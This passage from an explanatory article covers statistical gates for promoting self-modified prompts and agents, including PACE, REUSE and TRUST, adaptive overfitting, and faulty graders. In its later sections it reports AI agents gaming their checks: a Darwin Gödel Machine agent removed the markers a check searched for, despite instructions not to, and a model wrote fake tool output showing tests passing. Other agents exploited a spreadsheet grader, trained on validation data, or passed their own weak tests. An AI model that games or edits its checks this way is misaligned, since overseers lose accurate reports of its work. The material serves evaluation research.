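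The 2% applies to a single comparison, so out of 100 new networks no stronger than the incumbent, two would pass on average. The margin also rejects real improvements, since a network that would win 55% of games in the long run passes only about half the time. These rejections mattered little in AlphaGo Zero because training continued and produced another network 1,000 steps later.

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, had no gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that is trained continually and always plays with its latest weights. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. Since AlphaGo Zero had a strict gate, this result may make gates seem unnecessary.

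The two systems in the match differed in more than the gate. AlphaZero also took account of draws, stopped using rotated and reflected boards as extra training data, and mostly used one set of search settings for every game. These differences make it unclear whether removing the gate helped, but the result does show that a program can improve a great deal without one. Several features of self-play probably made this possible.

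The average update improves the network because training pushes it towards the moves the program finds by searching ahead before each move. With this search, the program plays far better than the network alone. For AlphaGo Zero, the difference was about 2,100 Elo points, where a gap of 200 means winning about three games in four. A language model that rewrites a prompt has no comparable source of better answers to copy.

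AlphaZero also played new games constantly, so it had no fixed set of answers to memorize. Winning at Go was the actual goal, whereas the shop's 200 questions only approximate what customers need. A weaker network would lose games because of its weakness and then train on those games, but a bad sentence in a prompt stays until someone removes it. In the meantime, AlphaZero's bad updates wasted only computing time, while a bad prompt affects customers.

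KataGo, a later Go program, kept a gate but made it looser. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) required a new network to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one. An equally strong network passes this test about 53% of the time, but one that would win only 40% of games passes well under 1% of the time. Passing is therefore almost no evidence of improvement, though the test does catch training that has gone badly wrong. Even with this loose gate, KataGo became stronger than Facebook's replication of AlphaZero with about a fiftieth of the computing power.

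### How much reuse can inflate a score

A proposer that works for weeks against the same 200 questions has none of these advantages. Adaptive data analysis is the study of such situations. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues established its central results in 2015, showing how a test set can remain valid even when earlier results on it shape later questions. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) restates one of these results.

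Suppose the evaluation set can influence the final model only through a message, such as a series of accepts and rejects, and that M different messages are possible. Each message leads to one particular model. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured and true scores of all these models differ by at most

√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of tasks and scores run from 0 to 1. The proof starts with a single model chosen in advance, for which the chance of a large gap shrinks exponentially as n grows. With M possible models, the total chance that any of them has a large gap is at most M times as big. Because M appears inside a logarithm, a moderately larger test set can make up for a huge number of possible messages.

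In the yes/no example, 100 accept-or-reject decisions allow 2¹⁰⁰ messages. With 100 questions and δ = 5%, the formula permits a gap of up to about 60 points, and the proposer inflated its score by about 50 points. With 10,000 questions, the same 100 decisions could inflate the score by at most about 6 points.

Telling the proposer less also helps. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder, a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that releases a new score, rounded, only when an entry clearly beats the best so far. Bertran and colleagues use a version that returns only "improved" or "not improved". They allow 50 attempts and stop after seven improvements, so the proposer learns only which attempts improved. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million ways the seven improvements can fall among the 50 attempts. With 5,000 test examples,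 the measured score of the seventh improvement is within 4.7 points of its true score.

### Evidence that overfitting is milder in practice

These bounds describe the worst case, and researchers who have looked for overfitting in practice have mostly found less. Bertran and colleagues summarise two studies from 2019. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, where contestants can see a public leaderboard while they work but a separate test set decides the final ranking. They found little sign of substantial overfitting. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored noticeably lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over.

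In both studies, people had written the entries. Bertran and colleagues tested whether the same holds for language-model agents. On eight data sets, including census records, images and text, a Claude Opus agent edited training code for up to several hundred rounds and saw only a validation score each round. They measured true performance on a held-out set that the agent never saw. The two scores stayed close on all eight.

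The proposed explanation is that good methods can be described briefly. A second agent compressed each method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent then had to rebuild the model from that prompt and the training data, without access to the validation set or the original code. In 38 of 41 cases, its model came within 5% of the original or beat it. A prompt that short can name an architecture and a few settings, but it can't hold the answers to thousands of test questions. Replacing the score with "improved" or "not improved" also did no harm, probably because the useful changes were large enough to show up without it.

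Bertran and colleagues made it easy for agents to overfit by giving them the validation examples, telling them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and, for several tasks, shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. Some agents trained on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out one. A fresh agent with a 128-token prompt failed to reproduce the validation score at any of these checkpoints. It also failed at 6 of the other 64. Rebuilding a candidate from a short description could therefore test for overfitting, at least of this blatant kind.

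The theory and the experiments are compatible because the bounds hold for any proposer, including one that tries to game the test, while the experiments with score-only feedback cover agents that try ordinary machine-learning methods on validation sets of at least 5,000 examples. Many teams have much less data. On ZayxShawn's 40-question test set, a greedy gate made 13 to 21 promotions per run even though no large improvement was available. The Darwin Gödel Machine chose its best Polyglot agent using only 50 tasks, and that agent did markedly worse on the full benchmark.

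False promotions can also be frequent when measured scores are close to true scores. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues with 2,000 evaluation examples, about a fifth of a greedy gate's promotions were false, although the final measured improvement overstated the true one by less than half a point. Most of those false promotions may have done little harm to accuracy. But each one replaces a version whose behaviour the team knows with one that might behave differently in ways the test doesn't cover, such as what it tells Norwegian customers about the return deadline.

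### When the system can enlarge its own options

A bound that counts possible models needs some limit on what the proposer can produce, and a system that edits itself may be able to remove that limit. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) analyzes when this matters. It groups every model a system could ever reach under its own rules for changing itself into one family, and measures the family's flexibility by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples for which the family has a matching model for every possible assignment of yes/no labels. If the VC dimension is 20, then for some set of 20 examples, the family has a model that fits each possible labelling, even a random one.

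Wang and colleagues prove that a learning guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the VC dimension of this whole family stays below some fixed limit. Under the guarantee, a system with enough data will very probably come close to the best model in the family, whatever kind of data it is given. Their example is a learner that separates points on a line using polynomials. Raising the degree by one never worsens the best possible fit to the data at hand, so a system that rewards fit and flexibility can count each increase as an improvement and keep raising the degree. If the degree has no upper limit, no amount of data is enough for the guarantee to hold.

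The proposed remedy is a gate that promotes a candidate only if it belongs to a model family whose flexibility was capped before anyone looked at the validation data, and its validation error is at least 2ε + τ below the incumbent's. Here ε is the most by which any model in the family is likely to be mismeasured. It counts twice because the incumbent's measured error may be too high while the candidate's is too low. The remaining τ is real improvement. If the system starts with a true error of 20%, the best possible error is 5% and τ is one percentage point, there can be at most 15 promotions. The gate can use the same validation data every time, provided that nobody adjusts the family, the cap or the margins after seeing it.

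The theorem assumes that the data come from one unchanging source, which isn't true of a shop whose products and customers change. The cap is also hard to apply. Wang and colleagues consider it an open problem to measure flexibility validly when a system changes several of its parts at once. They also acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than such worst-case results predict, so a system that exceeds the cap loses the guarantee but may still perform well.

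For prompts, a cap is easy to set but of little use. If a page holds 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible pages. By the formula above, the shop would need more than a million questions to be sure that every such prompt's measured score was within 5 points of its true score. With 200 questions, it would do better to limit the information the proposer gets from the gate and to count the comparisons the gate could make.

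## Statistical tests for promoting a candidate

The strictest possible gate would require a proof that the candidate is better, as the Gödel machine does. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design, the proof must show that making the change now is better than leaving the machine as it is and continuing to search, which might turn up a better change later. The proof can account for chance events if the machine has a probabilistic model of them. For the support shop, that would require two models nobody has, one of every question customers might send and one of how a language model responds to a page of English.

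*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The gate promotes a candidate only if its results would be very unlikely for a candidate no better than the incumbent. This is a weaker guarantee than a proof, because the gate has a small, known chance of being wrong and compares only average scores on a stated set or distribution of tasks, not all the possible consequences of the change.

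### An error budget

A test at the 5% level promotes a useless candidate at most one time in 20, but the risk grows with every further test. Wu and colleagues therefore limit the chance of making even one false promotion in the whole run. They call this limit δ and divide it among the tests. If test number k has the level αₖ, the chance of at least one false promotion is at most the sum of all the levels. One way to keep that sum within δ, however long the run lasts, is

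αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

The sum of the levels is a valid limit only if each test is valid by itself, so the order of events matters. The proposer can use all earlier results to write a candidate. The team then freezes the candidate, the incumbent and the scoring rule, records the level it will use, and only then draws the tasks for the test. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their levels. A script that crashed and restarted at k = 1 would use the same levels twice.

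The test also has to match what the team is adopting. If one set of trained weights does better on new images, the team has evidence for those weights but not for the training recipe, which might produce worse weights next time. To test a recipe, the team has to train several times with each of the old and new recipes and compare the results.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a small image classifier. They trained three copies of it further, at different learning rates, and chose the one that did best on development images. In 25,000 draws from a separate set of images, the chosen copy was right and the original wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate promoted the copy. The next round started from the promoted model and produced a candidate that scored 0.43 points higher on the development images. A greedy gate would have promoted it. In the test,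 the candidate was right and the incumbent wrong 401 times, and the reverse happened 405 times, so the gate kept the incumbent.

Two decisions show that the procedure can run, but not how often it goes wrong. Wu and colleagues also no longer count several older experiments as certified improvements. Graphics from those experiments marked candidates as accepted even though the statistical bounds shown beside them were below zero.

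### PACE

PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation), by the independent researcher ZayxShawn, treats a test as a series of bets on the candidate. The gate starts with an imaginary wealth of E = 1, an error level α, and a stake λ, which is the fraction of the wealth bet each time.

1. The candidate and the incumbent attempt the same task.
2. If both are right or both are wrong, the gate ignores the task.
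3. Otherwise, let w = 1 if the candidate was right and w = 0 if the incumbent was. The gate multiplies E by 1 + λ(2w − 1).
4. If E reaches 1/α, the gate promotes the candidate and stops. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the candidate.

ZayxShawn uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so each win multiplies E by 1.5, each loss halves it, and the candidate needs E to reach 20. Without losses, the candidate needs eight wins, since seven bring E to only 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6. With one loss it needs ten wins, and with two losses it needs eleven.

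To see why this controls errors, suppose the candidate is no better than the incumbent. Each disagreement is then at best a fair coin toss, and a gambler who bets half her money on the candidate each time gains nothing on average. If she starts with £1, her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, she could plan to stop at £20 and make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This result, Ville's inequality, covers the whole series of bets, so the gate can check E after every task and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after every task and stopping at the first success would promote useless candidates more than 5% of the time.

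The stake, λ, determines which improvements PACE can detect. With λ = 0.5, one loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so E tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. If the shop's best rewrite won 25 of its 40 disagreements with version 14, E would finish at 0.77, and PACE would reject the rewrite unless most of its wins came early. Even the best stake in hindsight, λ = 0.25, would bring E to only 3.5.

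ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models answering school mathematics questions. A separate language model suggested one change to the prompt per round, and the gates reused the same 40 questions throughout. ZayxShawn used another 120 questions, withheld from the gates, to check whether each promotion was false. In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was one large improvement among many useless edits. In the second, no large improvement was available, and the models answered with some randomness, as deployed models do. The first experiment had five runs per model and the second had three.

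| Experiment | Model size (billion weights) | Greedy: promotions per run | Greedy: share false | PACE: promotions per run | PACE: share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large improvement | 1.5 | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | 0% |
| One large improvement | 3 | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | 0% |
| No large improvement | 0.5 | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | 33% |
| No large improvement | 1.5 | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | 33% |
| No large improvement | 3 | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | 0% |

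PACE found the planted improvement every time. In the first experiment, it raised the larger model's accuracy by an average of 74 points, with a standard deviation of 4 between runs. The greedy gate averaged 54 points with a standard deviation of 30, because it sometimes promoted a harmful edit as well. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two gates produced equal gains. In the second experiment, PACE promoted a total of one candidate across three runs with each of the two smaller models. The 33% seems to be an average over the runs, in which case both promotions were false.

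But the first experiment was easy for PACE. A candidate can pass only if it leads by at least eight tasks, or 20 points on a set of 40. The planted improvement added far more than that, and most useless edits would fall well short of the threshold. ZayxShawn also planted a milder flaw, which was worth about 18 points to fix. PACE then gained 14 points on average. The greedy gate gained the full 18, but 17% of its promotions were false.

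### REUSE

PACE's guarantee assumes that the candidate was not fitted to the test tasks. Suppose a proposer has seen the questions and adds to the prompt the answers to eight that the incumbent gets wrong. The new prompt wins those eight disagreements and can pass at once, because their outcomes were not random. ZayxShawn acknowledges this limit. The theorem covers each candidate separately, and the evidence that PACE still works when tasks are reused comes from the experiments.

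REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution), by Sun and colleagues, extends the guarantee to reused tasks. The proposer has unrestricted access to separate development data, but from the evaluation set it receives only the gate's choice of which candidate to promote in each round, if any, without scores or failed tasks.

REUSE compares versions with a sign test. If the candidate and the incumbent disagree on M tasks and the candidate wins n₊ of them, the test calculates the chance that a fair coin tossed M times gives at least n₊ heads. For the shop's 25 wins in 40, that chance is 7.7%. The candidate passes if the chance is below a threshold that REUSE calculates for each round.

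That level depends on how many different histories the gate's decisions could have produced. Take one possible history, such as "reject, promote the third candidate, reject". Given this history, the proposer would have written the same next candidates whatever tasks were in the evaluation set, because the history is all it learned about them. A sign test planned in advance for this history is therefore valid. Nobody knows beforehand which history will occur, so REUSE budgets for all of them. In round t, after p promotions and with K candidates per round, each candidate gets the error budget

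δ(t, p) = α · wₜ · vₚ / ( C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1) )

where wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)) and vₚ = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)). C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p earlier rounds that ended in a promotion. One factor of K for each of those promotions counts which candidate won, and the last factor of K covers the candidates now being tested. The weights wₜ and vₚ spread the budget over rounds and numbers of promotions. Added up over every history, round and candidate, the budgets come to at most α, so with α = 5% there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement. The sign test uses half of each budget, and the other half pays for an estimate of how large the improvement is at least.

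Sun and colleagues also give a formula for the smallest improvement that the gate can reliably detect. With n tasks, and versions that disagree on a share d of them, it is approximately

√( 2d · ln(2/δ(t, p)) / n )

Suppose there are eight candidates per round, 2,000 tasks and 10% disagreement. In round 1, the smallest detectable gain is about 2.7 points. By round 200, after three promotions, it is about 6.3 points. There are about 660 million possible histories with that many promotions, but their number affects this gain only through its logarithm.

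With a small evaluation set, a candidate needs a large lead to pass even the first round. If the shop used REUSE to test 20 rewrites on its 200 questions, with 40 disagreements each, a rewrite would need 32 wins and 8 losses, a lead of 24 questions. If the shop first chose the best rewrite on other questions and tested only that one, 29 wins and 11 losses would be enough. The rewrite it promoted won 25 and lost 15, so it fails both tests.

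The guarantee also fails if the proposer learns more about the 200 questions than whether each candidate was accepted or rejected. This happens if the 40 failed conversations it read overlap with those questions, or if an engineer looks at the questions a candidate got wrong and adds a hint to the proposer's instructions.

Sun and colleagues prove that a broad class of gates with preset thresholds needs something like this rising threshold. Their proof describes a proposer that defeats schedules that rise more slowly. The proposer makes many arbitrary changes with no real effect and attaches a tiny real improvement to each. The gate accepts the candidates whose arbitrary change happens to raise the score on the evaluation set. These promotions are all correct, because each candidate includes a real improvement, but they reveal which arbitrary changes raise the score. The proposer then combines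 those changes without any real improvement, and the gate accepts the result. The proof uses graded scores, so it does not show that every gate with right-or-wrong tasks needs the same schedule.

### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues compared several gates on the task of recognising one type of tree cover in Covertype, a data set that describes patches of forest by features such as elevation and soil type. Each run lasted 200 rounds. In each round, Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, proposed up to eight changes to a standard machine-learning pipeline. They ran each gate 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 times with 10,000, and measured the true effect of each promotion on a held-out set of 50,000 examples.

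| Gate | True gain in points (2,000 examples) | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain in points (10,000 examples) | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
| Search in the style of the Darwin Gödel Machine | 3.89 | 6.4 | 34 | 4.03 | 18 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| 5% divided equally among 1,600 comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
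| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

The 5% test is a substitute for PACE that uses a fixed number of tasks and no betting. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy for repeated testing, divides the 5% equally among all possible comparisons. With 2,000 examples, it blocked most real improvements as well as the false ones.

REUSE did much better than Bonferroni, more because it filtered candidates than because of its budget formula. All the proposers saw scores on 20,000 development examples, but only REUSE required a candidate to clearly beat the incumbent on those examples before testing it on the evaluation set. REUSE therefore used the evaluation set only about four times per run. The budget counts tests on the evaluation set, not rounds of proposals, so at the fourth test, after three promotions, the smallest detectable gain is about 3.1 points instead of 6.3. Sun and colleagues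 also ran a version that tested one candidate in every round. It made no false promotions either, but with 2,000 examples it made only one promotion per run.

The final test still helped when the filter was weak. Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and let through any candidate that scored higher on it. In ten runs with the final test, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were no better than the incumbent and made 47 promotions, none of them false. Ten runs without the final test produced six false promotions. The final accuracy was about the same with and without the test.

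### Why the greedy gate did just as well

The greedy gate's 75 false promotions hardly affected its final accuracy, which averaged 7.04 points above the start, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. The greedy gate's median gain was slightly higher, at about 7.2 points against 6.9. Four of REUSE's runs gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, far more than any run of another gate, and its other 26 runs averaged about 6.5.

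The greedy gate worked despite its mistakes because real improvements were plentiful and the mistakes were small. The worst mistake lowered performance by 0.89 points, and later promotions made up for such losses. A team that can search offline for 200 rounds and deploy only the final pipeline might reasonably use a greedy gate, provided it measures the result on held-out data.

Once real improvements run out, any further promotion is false. In ZayxShawn's second experiment, the changes that the greedy gate promoted lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by an average of 4.9 points. The larger model lost no accuracy, although all its promotions were false, so the damage depends on how fragile the system is.

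False promotions also matter more when every promoted version goes into service. Nobody used the intermediate versions in Covertype, but the shop's customers would talk to every version it promoted, and the head of support reads every prompt before it goes live. With the greedy gate, she would read 13 prompts for the gain that REUSE delivered in about three. If Norwegian customers later got the wrong return deadline, the engineers would also have 13 changes to search through. Reducing this review work may well be a stronger reason to use a strict gate than the accuracy figures.

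### Limiting errors per decision or per run

ZayxShawn argues that controlling the error rate of each decision is enough. A gate that limited the chance of a false promotion to 5% for every candidate removed most of the greedy gate's errors, while a stricter method that adjusted for the whole sequence of tests sometimes missed the one real improvement. Sun and colleagues want a guarantee for the whole run, because a 5% limit per decision still allows an average of up to ten false promotions in 200 tests of useless candidates.

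In Covertype the 5% test did far better than this worst case, with four false promotions among 193. Most of the other proposals were probably so much worse than the incumbent that they had almost no chance of passing. The worst case requires a long series of candidates almost exactly as good as the incumbent, which might happen if the proposer mostly rephrases the same prompt.

Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations where they knew the true effect of every change. Testing each candidate at 5% produced a false promotion in 3.4 to 4.0% of runs, and a budget for the whole run reduced this to about 0.2%. But nearly all the false promotions that the budget prevented were of changes with no effect. The 5% test promoted a harmful change in only three of 8,000 runs. The budget also blocked real improvements. In one setting, where even the best changes were small, the gate with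 a budget accepted 0.32 improvements per run, compared with 1.30 for the 5% test. By the tenth test, the gate with a budget had less than a 5% chance of accepting one of the best changes. This was partly due to the particular test used, but no test with the same significance level and number of observations could have raised that chance above 15%.

Small evaluation sets make this worse. Gao and colleagues tested several gates on three reading and programming benchmarks, each with 200 validation tasks, using the language models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. They tried two versions of Wu and colleagues' gate. One never promoted a candidate, and the other made three promotions in 30 runs. In the same experiments, PACE gained 22 points on average.

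The choice therefore depends on how much harm one false promotion could do. A limit per decision suits a team that can restore an old prompt in an afternoon. If one bad promotion could leak customers' private details, a limit for the whole run is worth the improvements it will miss, and the team will need an evaluation set large enough to make promotions possible.

### Limiting the share of bad promotions

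Gao and colleagues' own gate, TRUST, is a compromise that limits the expected share of promotions that make the system worse by more than a tolerated amount. In the experiments, the limit is 30%, the tolerated loss is 10 points and a run lasts 30 rounds. If every round gets an equal part of the budget, the level of each test is 1% times one more than the number of promotions so far. TRUST uses bets like PACE's, so the first candidate has to reach a wealth of 100, but after three promotions a candidate needs only 25. The rule can loosen because one bad promotion is a smaller share of the total when there have been more promotions. In REUSE, by contrast, each promotion makes the next one harder. TRUST also uses a language model to shift more of the budget to candidates that look promising, and the guarantee holds even if the model judges them badly.

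| Gate (average of six settings, five runs each) | Gain in points | Share of promotions that were no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

TRUST gained more than PACE in all six settings and more than the greedy gate in four. The greedy gate's scores also fell after its best rounds, with the largest average drop in any setting being 8.5 points.

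These results are much better than TRUST guarantees. The guarantee would allow 30% of promotions to lower the score by 10 points or more, and it doesn't limit smaller losses. Five promotions that each lowered the score by 9 points would satisfy it, for a total loss of 45 points. Jean Feng and colleagues, who studied updates to medical software in 2021, call this gradual decline "bio-creep". A team can guard against it by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version. TRUST's guarantee also depends on a correction for reused tasks, and Gao and colleagues do not know how to determine the right size of that correction from data.

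Apart from Gao and colleagues' experiments, the evidence comes from tabular data, simulations, a small image classifier and language models with at most 3 billion weights. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026), from JPMorgan Chase, presents a fuller system for agents that repair software. Its gates use tests that stay valid however often someone checks the results, and each decision produces a certificate recording the outcome and the error budget used. But the gate for edits to the harness took too long, so Sengupta left it out when running the agents on real programming tasks.

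With Sengupta's additions, one model solved 28 of 52 tasks instead of 24, and another solved 34 instead of 29. Each result comes from a single run. Neither improvement would pass PACE's gate. Even if no previously solved task failed, the larger gain would amount to five straight wins, which would raise PACE's wealth to only 7.6.

### Gates with several criteria

Each of these gates tests a single score, and Sun and colleagues leave safety and cost to future work. The shop's rule already covers both right answers and improper refunds. It could also require that a reply cost no more than 1.5 times as much as before. A prompt that got ten more questions right but doubled the cost per reply would then fail.

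A team does not have to divide its error budget among several conditions if a candidate must meet all of them. A prompt that breaks the refund rule can be promoted only if it passes the refund test, so the level of that test limits how often this happens, regardless of the other results. Adding conditions does make good candidates fail more often. If four independent tests each pass a good candidate 80% of the time, all four pass it only 41% of the time. The team does have to divide the budget if the gate accepts a candidate for improving on any one of four measures, because the candidate then has four chances to pass by luck.

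For measures such as speed or politeness, the shop only needs some assurance that the new prompt isn't much worse. It can test whether any loss is within a tolerated limit, as TRUST does, and should again compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as the incumbent.

No test of this size can show that a prompt never promises an improper refund, as the refund rule requires. If a prompt makes no such promise in 200 questions, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence. With thousands of conversations a week, that could mean dozens of improper refunds. The shop could block such promises more reliably with ordinary code that checks every refund against the policy.

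### When to stop searching

A team can use the smallest detectable gain to decide when to stop. Once it exceeds the largest improvement anyone still expects, the gate will reject almost every candidate in further rounds on the same evaluation set. The whole search on Covertype typically gained about 7 points, so a gate that requires 6.3 points from a single change, as in the round 200 example, has in effect already ended the search.

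More tasks would lower the threshold, but with eight candidates and 10% disagreement, REUSE needs about 14,000 tasks to detect a one-point gain in the first round and about 79,000 in round 200 after three promotions. Starting again with a new evaluation set and a new budget takes fewer tasks, but it adds a new 5% chance of error, so the original limit no longer covers the system's whole history.

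Adding evaluation tasks doesn't help if the proposer isn't generating better candidates. Wu and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Qianshu Cai and colleagues (2026), *Safe Harness Self-Evolution*, that distinguishes failures to generate improvements from failures to certify them. The development data can help tell which is happening. If candidates keep doing clearly better on the development data but fail the final test, a larger evaluation set might reveal real gains. If no candidate does better on the development data, the team needs a different proposer or should stop.

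REUSE's guarantee covers all rounds at once, so a team can stop whenever it likes, even because the latest result looks good. The team should then report the gain that REUSE can certify. In the Covertype runs with 2,000 examples, REUSE could certify an average improvement of at least 3.1 points over the starting system, when the true improvement was 7.0 points. With 10,000 examples, it could certify at least 5.3 points, when the true improvement was 7.2.

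## Who controls the test a candidate must pass

A statistical gate can show that a candidate scores higher than the incumbent, but not that the score measures the right thing. Suppose the support shop's script marks an answer about returns as right whenever it contains the correct deadline. A prompt that makes the assistant list every deadline the shop has, for every country and product, would be marked right on every such question without telling customers which deadline applies to them. PACE would promote this prompt, and so would REUSE, whose guarantee covers only the score the script computes.

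A gain that comes from noise, such as six extra questions answered correctly by luck, tends to disappear on new questions. The gain from the list of deadlines comes from a fault in the marking, so it remains however many questions the staff add.

If the proposer also maintained the questions, perhaps because the shop's products change too often for the staff to keep up, the prompt and the questions could change together. A higher score might then only mean that the questions got easier.

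### Gains that come from the marking

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) audited the largest gains reported for systems that evolve prompts and other written instructions, including GEPA, in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. They took the rule that seemed most responsible for the gain from each set of evolved instructions and added only that rule to the original agent. In 27 combinations of model and benchmark where the reported gain exceeded 3 points, this one-sentence rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The rule typically suited a grader that accepted only one answer format, or a version of the benchmark that differed from the official one.

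They then repaired the evaluations that allowed such shortcuts, for instance by grading answers on their meaning, and scored the same instructions again. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8, and repeating the search on the repaired evaluations did not bring the gains back. The right format matters if another program has to read the answer, but the instructions offered almost no benefit to a team that wanted better reasoning.

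The size of a gain gives some indication of whether it came from noise or a shortcut. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Zeng and colleagues found that running two candidates once each and keeping the higher scorer picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Noise mostly produces small gains that vary from run to run, while a shortcut can produce a large gain that every run repeats. A real improvement can also be large, as when PACE removed a harmful instruction that ZayxShawn had planted, so someone has to read the candidate to find out which sentence produced the gain.

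A candidate can exploit a faulty grader even when the test tasks are secret. Huang, Nama and Alzubi (2026), in *EvoSkill v2*, describe a grader for spreadsheet tasks that compared the value stored beside each formula with the expected value, without recalculating the formula. An earlier version of their proposer exploited this by instructing the agent to repair the text of formulas and never recalculate. The grader now recalculates everything. In the current system, the proposer never receives the held-out tasks and cannot change which tasks count, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this isolation would not have prevented the exploit.

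A test can also miss the part of a program that a candidate broke. In *SEIS* (2026), agents rewrote the inference engine, the software that runs a language model. The first check used multiple-choice questions and read the model's probabilities for the options, so it never ran the code that generates text token by token. An engine could pass even if that code was broken. The team added tests that required generated answers, but some of the final engines still computed outputs for only part of the model's vocabulary.

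### The markers that disappeared

Zhang and colleagues found that an agent had exploited a test in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that evolves coding agents by letting them edit their own code. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which in very long conversations sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. One log showed six unit tests passing, though they had never run. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such logs stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code changes as tested.

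Zhang and colleagues ran the search for another 150 rounds to see whether it could solve this problem. The agent's code recorded special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent scored up to 1 for avoiding such imitations on three programming tasks, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every model call.

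Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its lineage had improved the tool logs and tried measures such as deleting invented tool output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but it had not solved the problem. One edit removed the markers that the check searched for, despite instructions not to change them, so the check found nothing.

A gate that used this score would have selected agent 114. Zhang and colleagues noticed the trick because the archive holds every edit, so they could read the one behind the perfect score. A reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for might well have approved the edit as tidying up, since its comments describe a move to a "structured format" for the log.

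The agents could not see the checking functions while they edited their code. Zhang and colleagues report that agents exploited the score more often when the functions were visible. But hiding the functions was not enough, because the check relied on markers written by code that the agents could edit. The shop would have the same weakness if its check for improper refunds read a log that the assistant's own code writes, because a candidate could pass by logging less.

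### When the proposer writes the tests

In the Chinese Academy of Sciences study *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Guo, Cao and colleagues gave the proposer control of the whole test. A language model edited both a program that plays an Atari game and the tests for that program. Each run started with a weak program and a few tests and lasted ten rounds. In every round, the model read the program, the tests and their results, then submitted new versions of the program and tests.

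Guo and colleagues measured true performance as the average score over 30 complete games. They never showed the model these games or their conditions, which included a console that sometimes repeats the previous action. The table shows the final scores with unrestricted edits. Scores from the model's own tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, are in parentheses.

| Model | Pong | Breakout | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
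|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −21.0 (0.91) | 9.0 (0.94) | 204 (0.97) | 110 (0.71) | 310 (0.96) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −16.2 (0.90) | 7.9 (0.91) | 1,572 (0.81) | 71 (0.70) | 282 (0.86) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −21.0 (0.92) | 0.0 (0.92) | 180 (0.93) | 0 (0.96) | 0 (0.95) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | −21.0 (0.96) | 19.1 (1.00) | 550 (1.00) | 100 (1.00) | 270 (0.96) |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.0 (1.00) | 7.4 (1.00) | 879 (1.00) | 0 (1.00) | 272 (1.00) |
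| *Random play* | −20.7 | 1.7 | 307 | 68 | 148 |
| *Human player* | 14.6 | 30.5 | 6,952 | 42,055 | 1,669 |

Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's programs passed all their own tests in all five games, even though its Pong program lost every point and its Seaquest program scored nothing. Across all seven models, every final self-score was at least 0.70, but 15 of the 35 programs did worse than random play. Six of those 15 were in Pong, where random play also loses nearly every point.

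A self-score of 1.00 usually means only that the program passed all its tests, and a Breakout test might check only that the paddle moves. Such tests can still help with debugging, but using them to choose which version to keep is a problem because a program can get much worse and still pass. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek's program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, rose to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its pass rate stayed near 100%.

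### How SEAL works

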